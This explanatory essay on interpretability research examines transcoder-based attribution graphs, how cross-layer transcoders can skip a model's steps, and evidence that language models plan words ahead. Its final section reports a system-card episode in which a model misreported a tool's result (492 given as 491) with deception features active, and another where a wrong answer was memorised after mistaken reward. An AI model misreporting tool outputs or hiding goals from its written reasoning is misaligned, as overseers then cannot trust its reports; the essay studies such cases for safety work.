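For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Transluce and Stanford researchers found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match those in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. The researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each group, which made it easier to change the answer.

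One neuron, which responds to "is" in statements about state capitals, had a surprisingly large effect. In most of 50 similar questions, changing only this neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state.

The descriptions fit the groups less neatly than this suggests. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit, which the researchers acknowledge is too large to interpret easily. For that reason, Arora and colleagues later built their automatic grouping and labelling on these circuits.

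Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that both types of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. But they kept only neurons above an activation threshold, whereas the later work selected neurons by their contribution to the answer. The two results are compatible because a few hundred neurons can control one answer even if neurons are generally a poor unit for describing what a model computes.

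Neuron graphs therefore solve only part of the problem with the garbled request. They would have neurons where the transcoder graph has error nodes, so a reader could trace the refusal back through them but might not be able to tell what those neurons represent.

RelP can help with suppressed units, depending on which version a researcher uses. The version for a single prompt multiplies a neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the output, so a neuron with zero activation scores zero and is left out of the graph. The version for pairs of prompts replaces the activation with the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. A neuron with an activation of 0 for Michael Jordan and 5 for Michael Batkin would score −5 times its estimated effect and could appear in the graph. This formula includes the comparison that revealed the "can't answer" features, but the researcher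 still has to supply a second prompt whose tokens line up with those of the first.

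## A two-step calculation shown as one step

Error nodes mark where a graph is incomplete, but a graph can also trace the whole output back through well-labelled features and still show different steps from those the model took. This is a particular risk with cross-layer transcoders, because they can merge steps that the model performs one after another.

The correct completion of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is Denmark. Ameisen and colleagues drew one graph for this prompt with per-layer transcoders and another with a cross-layer transcoder. The per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, Copenhagen features in layer 1 replace the whole path.

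### What merging gains and what it hides

If several layers only pass on and strengthen the same information, a reader learns no more from seven near-identical nodes than from one. Merging them shortens the paths, as the earlier comparison of average path lengths showed, and makes them harder to break. Per-layer transcoders must find the Copenhagen feature again at every layer, and if one of them misses it, the reader can't trace the path any further back. This probably contributed to the per-layer graph's much lower replacement score on the "telephone" prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two types of transcoder at equal training compute and found cross-layer transcoders better on some measures and about equal on others.

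But in the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues don't claim that the original model works this way, since per-layer transcoders are approximations too. If it does work this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model gets from Copenhagen to Denmark.

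Two situations can look the same in a cross-layer graph. In the first, several layers each add to the same feature, as if they were a single large layer, and one node describes them well. In the second, a later layer reads what an earlier layer wrote and turns it into something new, which should appear as at least two nodes. The graph can show either case as one node, because a cross-layer feature can write directly to the later layer's output.

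### A model whose steps are known

In a language model, nobody knows the true steps, so it is hard to prove that a graph has skipped one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gets around this with a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It calculates

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers, numbered 0 and 1, and each value has its own coordinate in the residual stream. The last column traces the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1:

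| Layer | Neuron | Value on the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | e = ReLU(a − b − 1) | 1 |
| 0 | f = ReLU(b − a − 1) | 0 |
| 0 | g = ReLU(c − d − 1) | 0 |
| 0 | h = ReLU(d − c − 1) | 1 |
| 1 | i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) | 1 |

Neurons e and f check whether a and b differ, and g and h do the same for c and d. In the example both pairs differ, so the sum in the last row is 2 and i is 1. If c were also 1, h would be 0, the sum would be 1 and i would be 0. The network needs two steps because layer 1 works only with the results of layer 0.

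A cross-layer transcoder can do without the second step. Consider a layer-0 feature with the activation

T = ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

On the example, T is 4 − 3 = 1. Changing the sign of any input value lowers the sum by 2, so T is zero on the other 15 input combinations. The feature's first decoder vector writes 1 to e and 1 to h in layer 0's output, and its second writes 1 to i in layer 1's output. Twelve of the 16 combinations activate at least one neuron, so a lookup table of 12 such features reproduces every output of both layers without any layer-1 features.

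The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs, and it learned a more compact version of this table. It reconstructed the network perfectly using eight layer-0 features, and no layer-1 feature was ever active. Four of the eight responded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they wrote the intermediate values and the final result directly. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the values that went with it. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but they recovered both steps, and their layer-1 encoder read only e, f, g and h.

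A graph of the cross-layer version would have no error nodes, so the replacement and completeness scores couldn't reveal the problem, but an intervention could. Removing e's output on the example lowers the sum in layer 1 to 1, and i falls from 1 to 0. In the lookup table, i stays at 1 because T writes it without using e.

A commenter on the work suggested also testing inputs other than 1 and −1, and the hand-built table fails this test. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original network has e = 2 and i = 2 − 1 = 1. In the table, only the feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = d = 1 is active, and it writes to e but not to i, so i is 0. The commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that this standard is too weak, since two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods, such as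 repeated addition and the method taught in school. That is true, but a method that never gives a wrong prediction is a much smaller practical problem than one that fails on slightly unusual inputs. The researchers report no test of their trained transcoders on such inputs.

### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

A transcoder is trained for accurate reconstruction with few active features, not for matching the model's steps. The sparsity penalty increases little when a feature writes to another layer.

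The penalty for each feature depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. If a feature has one decoder vector of length 1 and gains a second of the same length, the concatenated vector has length √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. A separate feature in the later layer would instead add a full penalty, bringing the total to 2. With N decoder vectors of length 1, a single feature's concatenated vector has a length of only √N.

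The tanh function in the penalty widens the gap. Suppose the other factors inside it multiply to 1:

| Arrangement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature, one decoder vector | tanh(1) = 0.76 |
| One feature, two decoder vectors | tanh(1.41) = 0.89 |
| Two features, one decoder vector each | 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 |

The extra decoder vector adds 0.13 to the penalty and the extra feature adds 0.76, about six times as much. Some transcoders have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of features active (TopK), so they aren't penalized for extra decoder vectors.

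The penalty counts the features active on an input and ignores the size of the dictionary, so it matters less that a shallow network usually needs far more units than a deep one to do the same job. In the Boolean network, a faithful transcoder that copied the five neurons would have an average of 1.25 active features per input. The table of 12 features would average 0.75, since at most one entry is active at a time. The transcoder that the researchers analysed had about two, because they had tuned the penalty to give that number. Their experiment therefore shows that training can arrive at a shortcut, though not the one with the fewest active features.

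Dictionary size still limits this approach. A table for 20 true-or-false inputs could need about a million entries, and the researchers concede that such tables may be infeasible in language models, where inputs vary much more. A table would be most practical for common phrases and memorised text.

### Signs in GPT-2 and Gemma

If transcoders trained on language models take the same shortcut, their early layers should have a disproportionate share of the active features. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which were trained jointly with an otherwise matched set-up, had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from the model's activations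 alone.

They then compared graphs for Gemma-2 2B by measuring how much of the positive contribution to the top logit came from features in each layer. With per-layer transcoders, the running total grew steadily with depth, whereas with the cross-layer transcoder nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. The prompts included memorised passages, hand-written sentences and text from the internet. The researchers report 60 prompts in the text but 45 in a figure caption.

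Both results fit the theory, but they would also appear if cross-layer transcoders worked as intended. A feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 is counted once, in layer 0, and is credited there with everything it writes later. Early layers should therefore look busier even if no step is missing. The Gemma comparison is weaker still because different groups trained the two transcoders. The researchers call the evidence indirect.

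### Reciting the MIT licence

Their most detailed example uses the MIT licence, a standard text included with a lot of software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. The two types of graph suggest different explanations.

In the per-layer graph, a group of late features that promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", combines with another that promotes present-tense verbs in general. Features for the list of verbs and for software licences feed into both groups. This graph suggests that the model uses its ordinary grammar and adds a memorised correction. The cross-layer graph also has a "say sell" feature, and one that is active on exactly the commas in this list. But these connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that represent single tokens or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart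 to the verb features. The cross-layer graph therefore suggests that the model reproduces the text from memory, without using its grammar.

The researchers tested the verb features on 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of them and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering the features with a factor of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence with a similar list, the same steering moved the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers argue that a general feature like this shouldn't be absorbed into a memorised one, because the model evidently uses it on other texts too.

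This is good evidence that the features' direction matters to the original model, but weaker evidence for the chain of steps in the per-layer graph. These late features directly promote present-tense verbs, so reversing them should make such verbs less likely whatever steps came before. The features also did not activate on nearly half of the prompts where they should have.

The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account may be correct here. If Gemma does recite the licence from a shallow lookup table, the intermediate structure found with the per-layer transcoders is an artifact. A commenter suggested that the case might show only that this particular transcoder missed a feature. One of the researchers replied that the training objective makes such omissions systematic, and said they were working on more cases. The licence example shows that the conclusion can depend on the choice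 of transcoder, but it doesn't establish which conclusion is correct.

A more direct test would cut the connection between two layers, so that layer A's output no longer reaches layer B. The behaviour should persist if B only repeats that output, and fail if B transforms it into something else. The researchers ran this test in the Boolean network, where the connection is easy to cut because each value has its own coordinate. In a language model, someone would first have to isolate the information that passes between the layers.

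### Proposed repairs

The researchers hadn't systematically tested any remedies, but they proposed several:

- Add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that two vectors of length 1 count as 2 instead of 1.41.
- Let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would also make training cheaper. In a model with 80 layers, a feature type for every pair of source and target layers requires 3,240 sets of decoder vectors, while a limit of five layers requires at most 400.
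- Penalise large differences between layers in the number of active features, at the risk of forcing features into layers that do little.
- Reward features whose activations correlate with those of real neurons in the same layer.

They considered the separate lengths the most promising. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen-3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, and found the penalty harder to calibrate. The tanh function may explain the small effect. In the example above, the new penalty for one feature with two decoder vectors would be tanh(2) = 0.96, still far below the 1.52 for two features. The change makes the two penalties equal only when they are small enough that tanh is nearly linear.

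Limiting how many layers ahead a feature can write would prevent the longest jumps, but it wouldn't have helped in the Boolean network, where the skipped step was in the next layer.

### A per-layer transcoder that memorises

Using per-layer transcoders removes this shortcut, since their features can't write to later layers. They can still learn the wrong mechanism within one layer, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated with an even simpler network. It replaces each number in its input with its absolute value, using two neurons per coordinate:

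yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most inputs are random and contain many zeros. Trained on these, a transcoder with a tanh penalty recovers the two neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the training data. At a frequency of 5%, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p as a whole and writes p as its output:

contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

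With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on p and writes the correct answer. The original network has no such unit and processes p like any other input. But the transcoder's penalty is lower with this feature, because it replaces the features for the first three coordinates, which have shifted so that they are no longer active on p.

How strongly these features form depends on the product of how often the input is repeated and how heavily training penalises active features. Real training text also contains repeated passages, such as software licences. A feature for one of these passages may be accurate, if the model has memorised the passage too, or it may exist only in the transcoder, and its label looks equally sensible either way.

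### Comparing how outputs respond

On p itself, the original and the transcoder give the same output. They differ in how the output responds to a small change. If the first coordinate rises by 0.1, the original raises only the first output. The memorising feature raises all three, because its activation depends on their sum. The Jacobian, the matrix of these responses, makes the difference visible. For the first three coordinates at p, it is

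original: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

memorising feature: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

Olah proposes adding a term to the training loss that penalises the squared difference between the two matrices:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating whole Jacobians for a large model would take an enormous amount of computation, but the penalty can be estimated by multiplying both matrices by a random vector v and taking the squared difference between the results. If each entry of v is 1 or −1, the squared difference in this example is 12 when all three entries have the same sign and 4 otherwise. Two of the eight possible vectors give 12 and six give 4, so the average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4) / 8 = 6, the same as the full calculation.

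This Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature in the toy model, although some of the remaining features stayed slightly misaligned. Olah expects two difficulties in other models. First, training could improve the match artificially by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features would be barely active, so they would add little to the sparsity penalty, but they would still change the Jacobian. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian should have one strong component for the active feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of the sharing. A perfectly matched transcoder would reproduce this noise along with the active feature.

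Olah calls the note preliminary and has low confidence in all of it. He also gives a reason not to be too pessimistic about per-layer transcoders. They have to match the original model's residual stream after every layer, and two sorting programs whose memory agreed after every operation would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder also has to match every layer, but it can compute a late layer's output from an early layer's input. This gives it more room to use a different method from the original model, as the Boolean network showed.

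### How faithful are trained transcoders?

Good reconstruction has since proved a poor guide to whether a transcoder has found the right units. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders in a setting where the true units are known. The transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01, but the directions in which its features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. An SAE did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465, which supports the choice of transcoders over SAEs.

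*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applied the Jacobian comparison to a real model. On one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the per-layer transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 means the matrices are proportional. Almost all of this came from features that closely match a single MLP neuron in both what they read and what they write. Those features alone reached about 0.3, while the rest reached about 0.05.

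The features that match neurons were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a dictionary of about a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, which is roughly the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations count separately. If Olah is right about superposition, even a faithful transcoder wouldn't reach a similarity of 1, so 0.3 is less alarming than it looks. The contrast between the two groups of features is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that many features help to reconstruct the output without responding to changes as the MLP does.

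In two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features less similar to any single neuron write more of their output to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The result is hard to interpret, though, because a feature that the model builds up over several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron even if the transcoder represented it correctly.

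### Training with faithfulness as the aim

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting each feature's encoder at the direction of a real neuron instead of a random one. After training, 92% of the encoders had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Transcoders initialized this way reached the same loss faster and had fewer features that were never active. But the researchers also found that many features barely move during training, so the high similarity may partly come from where the encoders started, and it doesn't establish that the features are more faithful.

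Another option is to train the transcoders on what happens after they replace the original layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this with a "bridging loss", a term that helps the transcoders' outputs work with the later layers of the target model. In a test without this term, the reconstruction error stayed very low, but replacing the original layers changed the model's predictions more, most of all when the last few layers were replaced.

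Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, go further and give up transcoders altogether. Their method, VPD, splits each of the model's weight matrices into a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction v and writes one direction u. An auxiliary network estimates which parts matter on a given input. Training then switches the other parts fully or partly off, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the model's output the most, and requires the output to stay the same.

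This requirement discourages lookup tables. Suppose VPD split one mechanism into ten narrow parts, each for a different context, and marked only one as necessary on a given input. Some combinations would leave the other nine switched on, making the output too large. In the researchers' tests, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they gave VPD eight times as much capacity. The number of active transcoder features, by contrast, grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

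They compared the methods on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For this test they trained the transcoders, like VPD, to preserve the model's final output. During training, each transcoder read either the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. A faithful copy of each MLP should work in both situations. The table shows how much the model's loss, originally 2.71, rose when they replaced all four MLPs:

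| Method | Same kind of input as in training | Other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern as per-layer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on activations that contain errors learn to imitate the MLPs and also to compensate for one another's mistakes. The best transcoders still beat VPD on the kind of input they were trained for.

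The result applies less directly to published attribution graphs, because their transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's output. Ameisen and colleagues hoped this would keep the replacement model closer to the original's method than training on the final output alone would. The comparison is therefore mainly a warning against judging transcoders by the final output, and it provides little evidence of how often transcoders trained the usual way skip a step.

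VPD also has weaknesses. When the researchers searched harder for damaging combinations, the model's predictions diverged sharply from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but it is unclear how much resistance is enough. VPD's parts also varied more between training runs than ordinary transcoder features did. The average similarity between the best matches from two runs was about 0.5 for VPD, 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.81 for per-layer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

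## Planning a word ahead: graphs as evidence about a disputed ability

Language models produce one token at a time, and researchers disagree about whether they ever choose a word well before they write it. The question matters for safety because a model that plans internally could pursue a goal its written reasoning doesn't mention. Much of the causal evidence comes from attribution graphs, starting with the graphs for a rhyming couplet.

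### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected Haiku to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme until features for the rhyme and the topic combined at the last position to produce "rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. The same "rabbit" features appear in a graph for the earlier word "like", where they promote features that are active before phrases such as "like a". The planned ending therefore seems to have influenced the comparison that leads up to it.

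Interventions supported both parts of this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku rewrote the line to end in "habit". They also tried suppressing both candidates and adding a "green" feature from another poem, at one token after another. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break, so strongly activating "green" isn't enough by itself to produce the word.

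To test the intervention more widely, the researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. Some of the published successes lead up to the word naturally, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", but others don't, such as the line about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green". One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The 70% success rate is good evidence that features at the line break can control the ending, but weaker evidence that Haiku writes towards it.

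Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned a word, or it may have planned one that the transcoder has no features for.

### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen turned the couplet study into a definition. Suppose a model has read n tokens. It has a plan for a word or concept t if some internal representation meets two conditions:

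- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce a context that suits t.

After "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from outputting "Austin" two tokens later. This would meet the first condition but not the second, because the model could predict the word in between, "is", without representing "Austin".

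A feature's label can't establish either condition. A feature labelled "accountant" may be active whenever the word is likely to follow, yet have no effect on what the model writes. Earlier studies had a similar weakness. Many trained a probe (a small network that reads information from a model's activations) to predict later words, and treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe would also succeed on a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and does no planning.

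The researchers tested the objection with prompts that gave the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3 8B it scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the new animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the original animal didn't change. The last token therefore carried information about the animal, but that information mostly didn't determine the choice. However, the researchers changed only one token, so a plan spread over several could have survived.

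### "An" before "accountant"

The main experiments used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and short prompts where a small word must agree with the word after it:

| Choice | Example | Coming word | Prompts | Correct on the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is | accountant | 458 | Over 80% for "an", in the 14B model only |
| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | 1 | 360 | 100% for "is", from 8B upwards |
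| "el" or "la" | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | pulpo (octopus) | 411 | At most 60% for "la" |

A model that always chose "a" would be right on 77% of the first set, so the real test is the cases that need "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". In the second task, every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the right verb, so even these two could do the arithmetic. When the models had to choose the verb, weak ones wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

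In the 14B model's graph for the first example, features for accounting activate features that promote "accountant", which activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen read some of these graphs by hand, then used a rule to find the relevant features in the rest. A feature counted if it was active on the last token of the prompt and promoted the coming word or its beginning. It also counted if the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The rule doesn't involve the article, so the features it selects won't necessarily affect the article.

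Ablating the features made the correct article less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, mainly where the article was "an". To amplify them, the researchers multiplied their activations by five on prompts that the model had got wrong. Amplifying the same number of random features from the same position didn't help, so a strong disturbance alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The result has two simpler explanations. The "accountant" features might raise the logit of "an" directly, with no intermediate steps, but their effects became much weaker when all other features were held fixed, which counts against this. Models might also store "an accountant" as a single unit. This is hard to rule out for articles but much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the features for the coming number also affected the verb.

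Among the middle-sized models, the 4B and 8B had far fewer features for the coming word active when they failed to produce "an" than when they succeeded, so weak activation probably explains many of their mistakes. But the 14B model had many such features active even when it produced the wrong article. A clearly labelled feature for the coming word therefore doesn't guarantee that the model adapts the words before it, and finding such features on a few successful prompts isn't enough to show that it does.

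### When the graph has no feature for the plan

The Spanish task produced little evidence of planning. Few features for the coming word were active, and some of those responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Changing the active features had little effect. Qwen-3 may not plan in Spanish, or it may do so through something the transcoders don't represent.

An experiment in Chinese shows one way to look for missing steps. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun. On ten prompts, the graphs contained features for the coming noun but often none for a particular measure word. When the researchers suppressed one prompt's noun features and added another's, the models switched to the other prompt's measure word in 20% to 52.2% of cases. Larger models generally switched more often.

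When the researchers held all other features fixed, the effect was about half as large. The rest of the effect must have passed through later MLPs, including parts of them that the transcoders did not capture. So the absence of a node from the graph was not evidence that the model skipped that step. Ten prompts are too few to say how common this is, but the comparison needs no new transcoder and would work for other tasks.

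### Rhyming without preparing the line

The agreement tasks require the model to look ahead only one word past the next. To study longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen returned to couplets and collected 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model wrote a rhyming second line for about 60% of them, or 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

The graphs for successful rhymes suggest a mechanism close to improvisation, which was also the first guess about Haiku. Features for the sound of the rhyme are active at the end of the first line, but the model writes most of the second line with little sign of using them. Towards the end of the second line, features that represent being near the end of a line become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, and attention heads carry information about the sound forward.

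Strengthening these features near the start of the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens early. Suppressing them reduced the rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets that those models had previously completed correctly.

One test for planning suppressed the sound features at the end of a couplet's first line and added those from another couplet with a different rhyme. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of planning. In the 8B and 14B models, the words before the rhyme also changed more than they would through random sampling.

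That isn't enough to show backward planning, because a line's words can change without setting up the new rhyme. The researchers therefore removed the last word from both the original and the changed lines, and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. It produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, so the changed words hadn't made the rhyme more likely.

The result counts against strong backward planning, but it doesn't exclude a weaker form. Steering failed to produce the new rhyme in most couplets, so many of the changed lines wouldn't be expected to build toward it. The rule for finding sound features also missed a fair number of them.

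Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning over a few words. Some graphs for the 14B model contain a feature for a particular word, such as "night", that is active before the model writes "in the night". When they strengthened such features while models continued simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote fitting phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only 10% of the outputs made sense and used the feature's word in a context adapted to it.

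### A simpler test that finds more planning

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion. They object that the case for planning in Haiku depends on a few examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. Their own tests cover 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and use no transcoders. To change a rhyme, they calculate a steering vector:

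s = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

Each average covers 85 first lines ending in that rhyme. The researchers added the vector to the residual stream at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. This produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed, except in the models that rhymed worst.

The test for backward planning gave the model the finished second line without its last word or the first line, and the model filled in the missing word without steering. For example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards rhymes with "light". The words "bathed in a golden" make "light" likely even without the first line. In every model, the word filled in for unsteered lines had the intended rhyme more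 often than chance would predict, and the rate was similar for steered lines.

The two studies can disagree because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and steered again, which may have helped the model find a rhyme regardless of what was in the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and did not steer again, which makes their test more sensitive to small effects. The second line can also pass their test because of its last few words alone, which would fit the short-range planning in Qwen-3 14B.

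But a shared topic could also explain the result of the more sensitive test. Lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" share a topic as well as a sound, and the average activation may contain both. A second line about light would then make "light" a likely last word even if the model hadn't planned it. Steering towards the same topic with a different rhyme would help to separate the two. Until someone does this, the evidence that models with a billion parameters already plan backwards in poetry is weaker than the evidence that researchers can steer their rhymes.

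The experiments also suggest that the plan's location differs between models. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them, but steering at the line break, where the plan appeared in the Haiku graph, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing the outputs of two attention heads with their outputs under steering recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word in four couplets.

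Such tests are cheaper than training transcoders, but they require a hypothesis about what to change and where. Here the Haiku graphs supplied it.

### Success on a quarter of prompts

Attribution graphs work less often than the published examples suggest. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their case studies are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is informal, with no fixed set of prompts and no stated criterion for a satisfying account, so it is only a rough guide to what another researcher should expect.

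*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, so the groups couldn't be adjusted to fit the results. But it didn't register its hypotheses in advance, and it chose cases because their graphs looked interesting, so it describes them as existence proofs. The couplet can show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often. Hanna and Ameisen's hundreds of prompts are better evidence about frequency, although their couplet graphs also cover only successful rhymes.

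The low success rate matters most when researchers find nothing alarming in a graph. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite possibly miss safety-relevant computation, so finding no problem is only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Two graphs in a system card

Anthropic has nevertheless used attribution graphs in a safety assessment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes graphs for two puzzling episodes. The researchers built them from crosscoders, a related kind of sparse dictionary, instead of transcoders. The report's broader conclusions about the model's alignment rely mainly on other evidence, including automated tests that produced thousands of transcripts.

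In one episode, a software tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer is 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model had meant to deceive. In the graph, one route ran from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result, and a stronger, competing route ran from an "ends in 91" feature on the question, where the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the model had retrieved its own earlier answer, not that it had set out to deceive.

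The graph supports the claim about where 491 came from. It is weaker evidence against an intention to deceive, because a deceptive model could retrieve the same number. Anthropic reports no intervention on either route, so this graph has less support than the one for the couplet.

Deception features were active on the tokens after 491, too late to have caused the number. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to put activations into words, also described the response as deceptive. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "are you sure?". Anthropic interprets these results to mean that the model first gave its own earlier answer as the tool's result and then registered that this report was misleading.

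The oracle's descriptions need the same caution as a probe's predictions. Anthropic also applied the oracle to the line break in the carrot couplet, and its description mentioned a rabbit as the likely punchline. This is evidence that information about a rabbit was present in Opus 4.6, but not that the model used it to write the next line.

In the other episode, which occurred during training, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but wrote 48. The graph traced "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, and the oracle described 48 as the standard answer. Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised a wrong answer. The graph alone would also fit a quick miscalculation during reading, but training records show that the model had mistakenly been rewarded for answering 48 to this problem, which favours memorisation.
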